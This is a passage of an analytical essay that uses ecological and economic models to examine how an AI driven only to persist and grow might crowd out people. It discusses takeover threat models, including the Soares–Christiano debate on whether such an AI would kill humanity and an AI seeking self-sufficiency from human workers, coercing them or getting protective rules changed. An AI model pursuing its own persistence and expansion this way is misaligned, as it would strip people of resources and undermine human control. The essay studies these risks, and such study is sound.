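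The fossils of meat-eating mammals give a clearer test. South America's main mammalian predators were the sparassodonts, relatives of marsupials. They ranged from 250 grams to more than 200 kilograms and included a sabre-toothed species. Scientists long assumed that the ancestors of today's South American cats and dogs had outcompeted them. Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022), in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)*, used 352 fossils of 66 species to estimate when sparassodonts appeared and died out.

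Sparassodonts began to decline about 17 million years ago, when their species started to disappear faster than new ones formed. The first northern carnivores, members of the raccoon family, arrived about 7 million years ago. They ate plants as well as meat, and sparassodont extinctions did not speed up when they came. Dogs, cats and weasels reached South America only after the last sparassodonts had died out, about 3 million years ago. Like many of the introduced birds on remote islands, they filled ecological roles that were already empty.

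Tarquini and colleagues also looked for other causes. Sparassodont species died out faster when there were fewer kinds of prey, and new ones formed more often when the climate was warmer. The rise of the Andes, which made much of the continent drier, may also have hurt them. Most of these links only just passed the study's test for separating a real pattern from noise, so they are weaker evidence than the dates. The most reliable link was that new species formed more slowly when there were already many sparassodonts. This could be because sparassodonts competed with each other or because their territory was split into ever smaller areas.

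*No evidence for niche competition* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) compares the climates in which the sabre-toothed sparassodont *Thylacosmilus atrox* lived with those of two sabre-toothed cats from the north. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.1 with *Smilodon populator* and 0.34 with *Smilodon fatalis*. All known *Thylacosmilus* fossils come from Argentina, where nobody has found *S. fatalis*.

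This evidence is weak on its own. The study had only 20 records of *Thylacosmilus*, and its main comparison used 12 of them, along with 10 records of one cat and 6 of the other. So few fossils cannot show that the animals never met, and a shared climate does not show whether two predators hunted the same prey. The absence of cats during the sparassodonts' long decline is a much stronger argument against Moravec's account.

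Some southern mammals also benefited from the exchange. Opossums, which are marsupials, and armadillos spread north and still live in the United States. But the sparassodonts are not a reassuring example for people. They died out after their prey dwindled and their surroundings changed, even though they seem to have had no superior competitor.

### Neanderthals

Modern humans replaced a close relative, the Neanderthals. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans settling in Europe. The two interbred, and most people alive today carry a little Neanderthal DNA. Researchers have tried to explain the disappearance with models based on competition, climate and pure chance.

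*An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) adds culture, such as tools and techniques, to the Lotka–Volterra equations for competing species. In the model, a population's level of culture rises with its size and in turn allows it to grow. A small group of modern humans with a sufficiently advanced culture could displace a larger group of Neanderthals, even if both were equally intelligent. The model shows that competition could have been enough to cause the extinction, but it assumes the cultural difference that produces this result.

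Climate may explain why the Neanderthals disappeared. *Impact of climate change on the transition of Neanderthals to modern humans in Europe* (Staubwasser et al., 2018) uses stalagmites from Romanian caves to date severe cold, dry spells to about 44,000 and 40,000 years ago. These spells roughly match gaps in the archaeological record, when Neanderthals seem to have abandoned parts of Europe. Modern humans may have moved into land that was already empty, as the northern cats did in South America. But Neanderthals had survived many earlier cold spells, so the climate explanation also has to show why they did not come back after the last ones.

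*Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (Timmermann, 2020) simulates climate, competition and interbreeding together as people spread across a map. In the simulation, rapid climate changes mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but did not cause the overall extinction. Neanderthals disappeared at a realistic time only when Timmermann made modern humans considerably better at exploiting scarce food. This favours competition over climate, though he chose the size of that advantage to fit the known outcome rather than measuring it independently.

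Kolodny and Feldman (2017) argue in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration and random species drift* that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without any advantage over them. In their model, small bands of both species are equally good at surviving. When a band dies out, another takes its place, and the new band's species is determined by chance. The only difference between the species is that modern humans keep arriving from Africa, while no new Neanderthals arrive.

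A simple example shows why this is enough. Suppose 100 bands live in Europe, 99 of them Neanderthal and one newly arrived modern human. If all bands are equally likely to die out or to spread, the modern human band's descendants have a 1% chance of eventually taking over the continent. If that line fails, another band can try later, and only one has to succeed for the Neanderthals to be replaced. After 100 separate attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is about 63%, and after 500 it is over 99%.

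Kolodny and Feldman found that, under a wide range of assumptions about population size and migration, the evidence could not rule out this explanation. That does not prove it correct, and they proposed it as a baseline that other theories should have to improve on. But if it is even roughly right, a population can replace another without being a better competitor, as long as it has a steady supply of newcomers from somewhere its neighbours cannot reach. Companies that keep installing new copies of an AI would give it such a supply, so the AI might recover from any setback, while a loss for people could be permanent.

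## Harm by taking over habitat and changing the environment

Neanderthals and modern humans needed much the same things, but a growing population can also eliminate species whose needs barely overlap with its own. Palm-oil companies have no use for the wild fruit that orangutans mostly live on, but orangutans still disappear when the companies replace their forest with oil palms.

The competition equations can describe this if the AI affects people but people don't affect the AI. Suppose each unit of AI converts enough land to lower people's carrying capacity by 0.05 units. If the initial carrying capacity is 10 for people (K_H) and 100 for the AI (K_A), the AI grows to 100 units and the human population settles at 5. If K_A rises to 200, people die out. Chesson's measure of niche overlap is zero in both cases, because it multiplies the two competition coefficients and one of them is zero.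 A low overlap therefore doesn't protect people if it is low only because they have no effect on the AI.

### How people came to outweigh the wild mammals

Human expansion is the best-recorded example of such growth. A thousand years ago, people farmed about 4 million square kilometres, less than 4% of the land free of ice and desert. They now farm 48 million, or 44% of that land, according to Our World in Data's *Half of the world’s habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024). Livestock take up 80% of this farmland, including the land used to grow their feed, but livestock and farmed fish together supply only 17% of the world's calories.

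Ecologists also estimate how much plant growth people divert from other species. They add what people harvest to the growth lost when farms and towns replace natural vegetation, then divide the total by what would grow if nobody used the land. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 19% in 2020, with 11% in managed forests and 68% on cropland.

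Worldwide, fertiliser and irrigation make cropland grow more plant matter than the natural vegetation would. But people harvest so much of it that everything else living there is left with about a third of what the natural vegetation would provide. Similarly, if an AI made land more productive for its own purposes, people would not necessarily benefit.

Other estimates of the diverted share vary. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025* gives 30%, measured against plant growth before industrialisation. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026*, an online companion to the next edition, gives 21%. The difference must come mostly from how the estimates were calculated, since farming did not shrink by a third in a year.

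Towns, roads and other built-up areas cover 1.6 million of the 131.6 million square kilometres that Matej and colleagues mapped. Cropland and grazing land cover about forty times as much, so people affect the land mostly by feeding themselves, not through the places where they live. An AI would likewise use land mostly for solar farms and mines, so the floor area of its data centres would be a poor measure of how much land it used.

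People now make up 36% of the weight of all mammals, and their livestock and pets 59%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). The thousands of wild species, from deer to whales, make up the remaining 5%. Fossil fuels, fertiliser and better crops have also raised the total, and land mammals now weigh about nine times as much as they did 100,000 years ago. The ninefold figure is shaky because estimates of wild herds before people spread are very uncertain, according to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, but the increase itself is clear. So a newcomer can greatly increase the total supply of resources and still leave its neighbours with less than they had before.

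### Killing on purpose and killing by accident

Hunters caused some of this decline by deliberately killing animals. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that the total weight of wild marine mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, though only about 2% of their species have gone extinct. Whalers killed whales for oil and meat, not out of hostility.

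A farmer who clears a forest usually isn't trying to kill anything except trees, but this kind of harm now does more damage to biodiversity than deliberate killing. *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (2022) combined studies that compared the causes of recent declines, and found that changes in the use of land and sea did the most damage worldwide. Direct exploitation, such as hunting and fishing, came second and pollution third. Climate change and invasive species mattered significantly less than the top two. The ranking covers only recent causes, so the order may be different in future.

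Harm done as a side effect can also be harder to stop than deliberate killing. The International Whaling Commission issued a moratorium on whaling in 1986, as the science magazine Nautilus reports, and marine mammals have recovered moderately in recent decades. The whales still had their ocean habitat, but orangutans can return to a plantation only if someone gives up the land and lets the forest grow back, which takes decades. Similarly, a rule against killing people would do little to restrain an AI that was replacing people's fields with solar farms, unless the rule also made the AI give up the land.

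### The bacteria that filled the air with oxygen

Cyanobacteria, the first organisms to release oxygen, changed the conditions for nearly all life. Unlike people, they had no knowledge of what they were doing to other species. They used sunlight to split water, kept the hydrogen and released the oxygen as waste. For a long time, dissolved iron and volcanic gases reacted with the oxygen about as fast as the bacteria made it, but around 2.4 billion years ago oxygen began to build up in the air.

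Oxygen forms reactive molecules that damage cells, so the oxygen that the bacteria released as waste would have poisoned many organisms that had evolved without it. Oxygen also removes methane, a greenhouse gas that had probably helped keep the early Earth warm, so on this account the bacteria helped to freeze the planet.

The evidence that oxygen rose is very strong. Older river sediments contain grains of pyrite, a mineral that breaks down in air like today's. A pattern of sulphur isotopes that forms only when the air has almost no oxygen also disappears from the rocks at about this time. The link between oxygen and the ice ages is less certain, because some of them may have begun before oxygen rose. The evidence for mass death is the weakest. Oxygen must have made many places uninhabitable for organisms that could not tolerate it, but microbes leave so few recognisable fossils that nobody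 can count the species lost.

Many of those organisms' descendants are still alive, in deep mud and in the guts of animals. Scientific American describes their survival as a reason for hope, because new ways of living do not abolish all the old ones. But they survive where oxygen doesn't reach them. The equivalent for people might be sealed settlements with their own air and food, which could perhaps save the species but could hardly save eight billion people.

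### The first forests

The evidence that plants did harm in the Late Devonian is weaker than the evidence that cyanobacteria did. Forests first spread about 385 million years ago. In the 1990s, the geologist Thomas Algeo and colleagues proposed that tree roots broke up rock and released phosphorus, which rivers carried to the sea. The phosphorus would have fertilised algae, and microbes decomposing the dead algae would have used up the oxygen in the water, suffocating animals on the seabed. The new plants also removed carbon dioxide from the air, which would have cooled the climate.

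If this is right, trees killed reef-building animals without touching them or benefiting from their deaths. The middle of the causal chain is well supported. Black, carbon-rich shales from the period show that large areas of seabed lacked oxygen, and fertiliser from farms creates dead zones in coastal waters today by the same process.

It is harder to show that trees caused the Devonian extinctions. Forests spread over millions of years, while the extinctions came in several pulses, so something else, possibly volcanic eruptions in Siberia, probably helped set the timing. Some palaeontologists also think diversity fell largely because fewer new species formed, not only because old ones died out faster. Richards and colleagues were therefore right to call plants only "a cause" of the extinction. The oxygen case is better evidence that mindless growth can transform the whole planet, though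 the Devonian case is a plausible example of how such growth might kill organisms far away.

### Are people the gorillas?

Many writers explain the danger of advanced AI by comparing people's future position with the present position of other animals. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* has three steps. The first is that people control the world, and have driven other animals extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. The second is that if another "species" with better abilities appears, people will lose control over the future, which will then lose most of its value. The third is that AI will be that species. "The gorilla problem" is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's name for the question of whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy among much more intelligent machines.

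AI Impacts also lists objections to the first step. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not seem to dominate them. Calculators are better at arithmetic than any person, but this gives them no power over people. People may also owe their position more to culture, which lets them store and share what they learn, than to individual intelligence.

These objections weaken the claim that intelligence automatically brings dominance. They are much weaker against an ecological version of the argument, because cyanobacteria transformed the atmosphere without any intelligence. In that version, people are in the same position as gorillas if an AI can change their environment on a large scale and they cannot stop it. Intelligence matters only to the extent that it helps the AI do this.

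One reply is that many animals do very well beside people, but these animals owe their numbers mostly to being useful or pleasant to people, and numbers are a poor measure of welfare. The world's dogs weigh as much as all its wild land mammals, and cattle alone make up more than a third of the weight of all mammals. Poultry outweigh wild birds, probably by more than two to one, yet people fatten many chickens and slaughter them at six weeks. An AI that treated people this way would be benign in the weak sense but not harmless.

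WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* found that monitored populations of wild vertebrates shrank by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2022, yet about half of them were stable or growing. The 73% is an average across populations, so it does not mean that 73% of the animals have gone. These figures show that wild animals can survive alongside a dominant species. But WWF attributes much of the stability and growth to conservation, which an AI that only wants to persist and grow would not value for its own sake.

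Mountain gorillas, for example, have grown in number from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand, because rangers protect them from poachers and vets treat their injuries. Part of the motive is money, since tourists pay well to see them. But many of the people who fund this work will never visit, and simply think the world would be worse without gorillas. The imaginary AI would not care about people in this way, so in this respect they would be worse off than gorillas are now. It might spare people who were useful to it, as a government might protect gorillas for the tourist revenue, but it would not give up a single solar farm to save people for their own sake.

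People would be much better off than gorillas in another respect, because they are building the AI, whereas gorillas had no say in how human beings turned out. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, expresses the worry as a joke: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." People, as the inventors, can be careful. Richards and colleagues point out that people would have a chance to intervene at each step towards a fully automated economy, from mining to chip-making.

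This is the best objection to the gorilla comparison, but it mainly concerns whether anyone will ever build such an AI. In the thought experiment, the AI already has a growth drive, so people have missed their best chance to prevent harm. They could still refuse to let it own land or run power stations, but that would work only if no company or country allowed it first in order to profit.

### What machines might do to the planet

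An AI would be unlikely to change the Earth's environment to suit its servers. Servers work best in air that is clean, fairly dry and not too hot, because salt, dust and damp corrode their metal parts. An AI could therefore benefit somewhat from less oxygen and moisture in the air, but sealing the servers in boxes full of nitrogen would be far easier than changing the atmosphere.

Such an AI would be more likely to damage the air and water as a by-product, as the cyanobacteria did. Burning gas or coal would add carbon dioxide, chip factories can leak powerful greenhouse gases, and mines can poison rivers. An AI might avoid these harms by choosing cleaner methods, but it would still produce heat, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up warming its surroundings.

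The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, and the heat from using it comes to about 0.007 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Globaïa puts humanity's current effect on the planet's energy balance, mostly from greenhouse gases, at 3.1 watts per square metre. Electricity use would have to grow about 450-fold for its heat to have an effect that large.

Each extra watt per square metre would eventually warm the planet by about 0.3°C if the only response were that a warmer Earth radiates more heat into space. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the air raise this to about 0.8°C. The table uses these two values as its range and assumes an AI that starts with as much electricity as the world generates today and doubles its use every two years.

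| AI's electricity use (today's world supply = 1) | Years to reach it | Heat (watts per square metre) | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.007 | Less than 0.01°C |
| 100 | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2–0.5°C |
| 1,000 | 20 | 7 | 2–5.5°C |
| 10,000 | 27 | 69 | About 20°C or more |

The warming would lag behind the heat by decades, because the oceans warm slowly. But the table leaves out heat lost at power stations. A typical nuclear plant releases about two units of waste heat for every unit of electricity, so an AI that relied on nuclear power would reach each level of warming with about a third of the electricity.

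Solar power adds less heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. The extra heat comes from panels being darker than whatever they cover. Bardi gives 200 watts of sunlight per square metre for the best sites. If desert sand reflects 35% of that and panels reflect 10%, covering the Sahara with panels would add about 0.9 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth. The panels would generate about a hundred times today's electricity, and nuclear plants producing the same amount would add about 2 watts per square metre. Computers that stayed in space would add no heat to the Earth, but any power beamed down from space would all end up as heat here.

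Waste heat is therefore no reason to fear an AI that only wants to persist. The 10,000 data centres in the earlier example, which gave an AI a 99.9% chance of lasting a thousand years, would add only 0.002 watts of heat per square metre. If an AI kept growing on Earth, its heat would become a serious problem once it used around a thousand times today's electricity supply, even if its power were otherwise clean.

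Such an AI would have some reason to limit the warming, since hotter air makes computers harder to cool and rising seas would flood its coastal sites. But much of the Earth could become too hot for people while it was still cool enough for computers. Chips routinely run at 70°C or more, while people cannot survive for long outdoors once the air is saturated with moisture and hotter than about 35°C, because their sweat no longer cools them.

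## Whether dependence, trade and low cost would protect people

An AI that relied on people to repair its power lines would lose its maintenance crews if it made the Earth too hot for them. An AI that wanted to persist would presumably avoid this, so it might protect people because it needed them, even though it did not care about them. People might also be able to earn a living by trading with it, or leaving them alone might take so few resources that it never bothered to harm them.

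### An AI that needs people

Richards and colleagues argue that AI's dependence on people would protect humanity. People supply AI with electricity, raw materials, chips and networks, so in their view the two sides are not competing for resources at all. They say a superintelligent AI would presumably recognise this and try to preserve humanity, because people are as fundamental to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to people. They add that natural selection often favours cooperation between species, and they think mutualism, in which both sides gain, is far more likely here than competition.

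Richards and colleagues also write that this protection would disappear if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centre construction and cable-laying all ran without people. A superintelligent AI might then decide that people were superfluous or a drain on resources. They expect that degree of automation to take a long time, partly because robots, unlike software, can't copy themselves almost instantly.

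A small change to the competition equations can represent this kind of dependence. Suppose each billion people can maintain ten units of AI, and machines can maintain another M units by themselves:

dA/dt = r_A A (1 − A/(10H + M))

The equation for people stays as it was, with a carrying capacity of ten billion and each unit of AI taking up 0.05 units of their room. The two populations then settle at these sizes:

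| Units of AI that machines can maintain alone (M) | People settle at | AI settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 67 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 100 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 133 |
| 150 | 1.7 | 167 |
| 200 | 0 | 200 |

When M is zero, the AI cannot drive people extinct, because it shrinks whenever their population does. It also has a selfish reason to treat them well. If it kept off their farmland and did them no other harm, the population would be ten billion and could maintain 100 units of AI instead of 67. This is the best argument that an indifferent AI might be benign in the strong sense, but the argument holds only while people can maintain machines that the AI could not maintain itself with fewer resources.

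People have always needed plants, but they have still cleared about a third of the world's forests since the last ice age, and much of that land now grows crops or grass for livestock. Their need for plants protected the plants that served them best. An AI that needed human workers might likewise keep some people and replace the rest.

Depending on people would also endanger an AI that wants to persist, because people go on strike, fight wars and might decide to switch it off. If the chance that people would permanently stop maintaining it were 0.1% each year, the AI would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. So it would have reason both to protect its workers and to build machines that could replace them.

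### How much of the work machines can do

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. Today's systems are clearly not self-sufficient. To persist without people, they would have to keep their power stations running and replace worn-out chips. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and construct buildings to house them.

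*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about how soon AI could do without people. Lee suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks. They still need people when a machine breaks, and much of what those people know is not written down. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on what these workers know because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

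Electricity also depends on people. Many solar farms and hydroelectric dams run for days with nobody on site, but people still build them, replace their transformers and repair the lines after storms. Lee expects the last few percent of such jobs to be the hardest to automate, because they are scattered across many places. If a machine in a Chilean mine jams in a way no robot can fix, a person has to be there to fix it.

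Robots that could do this sort of odd job are selling quickly but doing little work. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth. Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that most humanoids are still in laboratories and showrooms. Alex Zhou, the founder of a robotics company, estimated that about 20,000 were installed in 2025 but only a few thousand were working, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Agility Robotics, which has sold humanoids commercially for longer than its rivals, earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots.

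Companies plan to deploy many more humanoid robots. The logistics company GXO hopes to deploy up to 1,000 in its warehouses over four years if trials go well, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Tesla has begun producing humanoids and could ship them to customers in 2027, Owens (2026) reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*.

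Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty, and his median guess is fifty years. He points to the delivery robots he saw on a university campus six years earlier, which worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere but still haven't. A robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is a poor substitute for a human body that can work for decades.

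Part of their disagreement is about growth rates. At the present pace, factories will ship about 50,000 humanoids in 2026. Output would reach 50 million a year in about ten years if it doubled every year, or in about five if it quadrupled every year, as Sellers reports it did in 2026. The small number at work today is therefore weak evidence of how many there will be in the 2030s, though even 50 million robots would not replace people if they had clumsy hands or kept breaking down.

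An AI would not have to push for this automation itself. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can, because it will be faster and cheaper. These companies profit from AI's dependence on people, but automating their work would help end that dependence.

### How many people usefulness would protect

People could probably wipe out honeybees, but they keep roughly 100 million hives because bees make honey and pollinate crops. Some writers hope that a powerful AI would look after people for similar reasons. The comparison shows that a much stronger species can have a lasting interest in keeping a weaker one alive, even when the weaker one sometimes hurts it.

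Beekeeping also shows how limited this protection can be. Beekeepers take the honey and often feed the bees sugar syrup instead. They truck hives from farm to farm and kill queens that lay too few eggs. Most of the world's 20,000 or so bee species get no such care, and some lose food to the honeybees. An AI that kept people because they were useful would have no reason to keep more of them than it could use, or to give them a better life than their work required.

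Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. If the number were 50 million, and each worker needed five others to grow food, raise children, provide medical care and so on, the AI would have a use for about 300 million people, less than 4% of the world's population. Nobody has done a proper count of the jobs, which Cotra would like to see.

If the AI became ten times as large with the same technology, it would need ten times as many workers, so its drive to grow could at first make people more valuable. But if the AI doubled in size every two years while the number of workers needed per machine halved every year, its total need for people would halve every two years. If it needed 50 million people at the start, it would need fewer than 50,000 after twenty years.

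Usefulness would not guarantee freedom either. Lee imagines a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces through which it tells them what to do. He hopes people would not put up with it, and while the AI still needed tens of millions of them, they could refuse together. Cotra points out that this changes once the AI needs only a few thousand people, because it might coerce that many or find enough volunteers. But skilled work is hard to force out of people. An AI that needed good electricians might get better repairs from ones who were healthy, well paid and free to leave.

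### The cost of leaving people alone

An AI that no longer needs people might still leave them alone because killing them is not worth the trouble. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues against this idea in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), which assumes an AI that is completely indifferent to people and much more capable than they are.

His main point also counts against Bardi's hope that AI would move into space. The AI does not have to choose between the Earth and the rest of the universe, so it would burn plants and animals for fuel if they held more energy than it took to collect them. Soares recalls, without having checked, that burning everything alive on a square metre of land yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on it. An AI in a hurry might find that worth taking. It might also surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would freeze the Earth whether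 or not the AI had any use for what lived there.

Soares also argues that people would be a threat because they had just built one superintelligent AI and could build another. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill them than to watch them all forever. He also expects the AI to find something more useful than people to make out of the same atoms. Americans had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors replaced them. Many of the horses alive today exist because people like horses.

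Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on Soares's essay that it ignored how little the AI would gain by killing everyone. He guessed that the AI would get between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. The Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that took all the rest would give up a share near the top of this range.

Christiano argued that sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources that even a slight preference would decide whether it did so. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting landscapes they will never visit or honouring gods they do not believe in. An AI that people had built and trained might easily end up caring about them a little, though it might also come to dislike them slightly. Christiano thought an AI takeover had roughly a 50% chance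 of killing billions of people, mostly because rival AIs might fight one another or a weaker AI might kill people while taking power.

This is a good reply to the claim that real AI systems would almost certainly kill everyone for their atoms. It works much less well for the AI in the thought experiment, which wants only to persist and grow. That AI places no value on sparing people in itself, not even a trillionth. Soares similarly answered that his essay was only about an AI with no concern for people at all.

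The significance of Christiano's estimate also depends on whether the AI cares only about its eventual size. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI's expansion by something like a month, which would hardly affect how much of the universe it eventually reaches. But an AI that doubled every two years and lost a month would be about 3% smaller on every date until it ran out of room. An AI that cared about its size next year as well as in a billion years would count that as a real loss. The loss would be larger while the AI was confined to Earth, because people farm so much of the usable land.

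Sparing people would take so few of the AI's resources that a weak practical reason can still protect them as well as a weak preference can. Another commenter mentioned trade, scientific research and uncertainty about how other powerful beings might react. Suppose that sparing people uses a trillionth of the AI's resources, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they will later help it to grow by a billionth. The expected gain then exactly equals the resources used. But a one-in-a-trillion chance that people would destroy the AI would cancel that gain, and nobody can estimate chances that small. An AI interested in people for research might also need only a few thousand of them.

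At least at first, the imaginary AI may have more to lose by fighting people than it would gain from their atoms. It is about as capable as a large company, so it could not take the Sun apart and might well lose a war. It would have good reason to stay within the law and buy what it needed.

### Buying people out of the necessities of life

People are safer if an AI buys resources than if it attacks them, but its buying can still leave them without enough. Moravec predicted that robot industries would price people out of the necessities of life, which is the market version of the R* rule.

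In the passage that Joy quotes, Moravec also expected taxes to give people some "breathing room". Governments could tax the robot industries to support people "in high style", perhaps for a long time. He thought people's main job in this century would be to keep the industries cooperative by passing laws that required them to be nice. But this support would last only as long as governments could enforce such laws, and he expected robots to succeed humanity eventually.

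Many economists are less worried because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. *AGI will not make labor worthless* gives the example of a highly skilled worker who would outperform everyone else on an assembly line but cannot work there and teach at a university at the same time. An AI would also have limited time and machinery, so it might pay people to do some tasks and use its own resources for more valuable ones.

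The principle is correct, but it does not guarantee a living wage. Suppose a person needs ten portions of food a day. The AI has bought the good farmland, and in a day the person can either grow four portions on the land that is left or clean eight solar panels. A robot can grow 100 portions or clean 100 panels.

In the time the robot takes to clean one panel, it could grow one portion of food. In the time the person takes to clean one, the person could grow only half a portion. So they can both gain if the AI gives the person between half a portion and one portion per panel. At three-quarters of a portion, the person cleans eight panels and receives six portions instead of growing four. The robot spends 6% of its day growing that food instead of 8% cleaning the panels.

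The trade leaves both sides better off, but the person is still starving. Even at the best rate the AI would accept, cleaning eight panels would earn the person only eight portions. If robots became ten times better at cleaning, the AI would give at most a tenth of a portion per panel, and the person would do better to go back to growing four portions a day.

Comparative advantage shows that both sides can do better by trading than by not trading, given what each owns at the time. It doesn't show that people would be as well off as they were before the AI arrived. If the person in the example still had good land that produced twelve portions a day, trade would be harmless because they could refuse any bad offer and still eat well.

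Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, made the same distinction in an interview with Pethokoukis (2022), *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*. He said the theory predicts that both sides can gain from an exchange, but not that the terms will be good enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* uses the example of horses to show that no economic law guarantees enough jobs or decent pay.

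### What could happen to wages

Past automation has not made workers poorer. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* notes that new tasks for people seem to have appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) accepts this record but thinks it may not continue if AI can do every job, including the new ones.

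Barnett's argument starts from a standard equation for an economy's output. With some invented numbers for the exponents, it is

Y = C L^0.6 K^0.3

where L is the amount of labour, K is the amount of equipment and buildings, and C is the level of technology. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the extra output from adding one more worker. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by ten and nothing else changes, the wage falls to about 40% of what it was. If equipment grows tenfold too, the wage falls only to 79%, and technology would have to improve by about 26% to make up the difference.

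The wage still falls in the second case because the two exponents add up to 0.9. The remaining 0.1 represents inputs, such as land, that investment cannot increase. If no input were in fixed supply, labour and equipment could grow together without reducing wages.

Barnett thinks better technology may keep wages up for many years, but he does not think technology can improve forever. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, more AI workers on the same land will push wages down. Wages used to have a floor because human workers died when pay was too low, which made labour scarce again. The floor could be much lower for AI workers if they needed less energy to do the same job.

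Barnett estimates about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These are guesses, and wages that low would not necessarily mean starvation, because people could live on dividends, state benefits or charity. Some shareholders in robot companies might be very comfortable without a job.

### Who owns the land

Korinek has modelled people and AI as two populations that both work and both use up goods. In Korinek's *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), each population grows when it gets more than it needs for its upkeep and shrinks when it gets less. They share a fixed resource, such as land. A simple version has output

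Y = T^λ (p_H H + p_A A)^(1−λ)

where T is the amount of land, λ is the share of output that goes to landowners, and p_H and p_A are how much work one unit of people and one unit of AI can do.

Suppose one unit of land supports one unit of people when there is no AI, and landowners receive half of all output. Then an AI arrives that does four times as much work as people for the same upkeep. The outcome depends on who owns the land.

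| Who owns the land | People | AI | Human wage, as a share of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with no AI | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| People | 1.33 | 0.67 | 25% |
| AI | 0 in the long run | 4 | 12.5% |

If people own all the land, the AI allows a third more of them to live there. Their wages cover only a quarter of what they need, but rent covers the rest. If the AI owns all the land, people have only their wages, which cover an eighth of what they need. The machines are equally productive and equally indifferent to people in both cases.

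An inefficient AI would not help people even if people owned everything. In this example, the AI uses up more than it adds unless it does more than twice as much work as people for the same upkeep. Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) describes machines as competitors when their productivity is low and as possible partners when it is higher.

Korinek also rejects the idea that an economy needs human customers. Machines could produce things for other machines, such as chips, power stations and spare parts. In his general model, if machines keep becoming more productive, human wages and numbers both shrink towards zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

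- Machines have no property rights, and people keep everything beyond the machines' upkeep.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into the things people need.
- Machines cannot get something essential to them without human labour.

Ecologists would call the second condition separate niches, and the third is the dependence that Richards and colleagues rely on. Only the first condition could protect people from an AI that needed their land but no longer needed them.

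Even if an AI respected property rights, people could lose their land by selling it. An AI could offer a farmer far more for a field than any other farmer would, and the farmer might sensibly accept. After a few generations of such sales, people might own very little land. Korinek therefore suggests a "human reservation", meaning property rights with limits on them, and a regular income that covers people's basic needs. He also suggests steering technology away from harmful kinds of progress. Someone would have to enforce all of these measures, and an AI with a growth drive would have a reason to get the rules changed.

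### Data centres and prices so far

AI is already pushing up some prices. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reported that technology companies spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018, and quoted Korinek as saying that everything valuable to artificial agents, such as specialised labour, was becoming more expensive. Higher prices hurt buyers but help sellers, who in this case presumably included programmers.

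Electricity is a more worrying example. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but they cluster in a few places. PJM, which runs the largest power grid in the United States, holds auctions to pay power stations to be available when demand is high. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26, then to about $329 for 2026–27, the maximum allowed under a price cap. PJM's independent market monitor attributed more than $9 billion of the $14.7 billion cost for 2025–26 to data centres, including some not yet built. Households pay part of this through their electricity bills.

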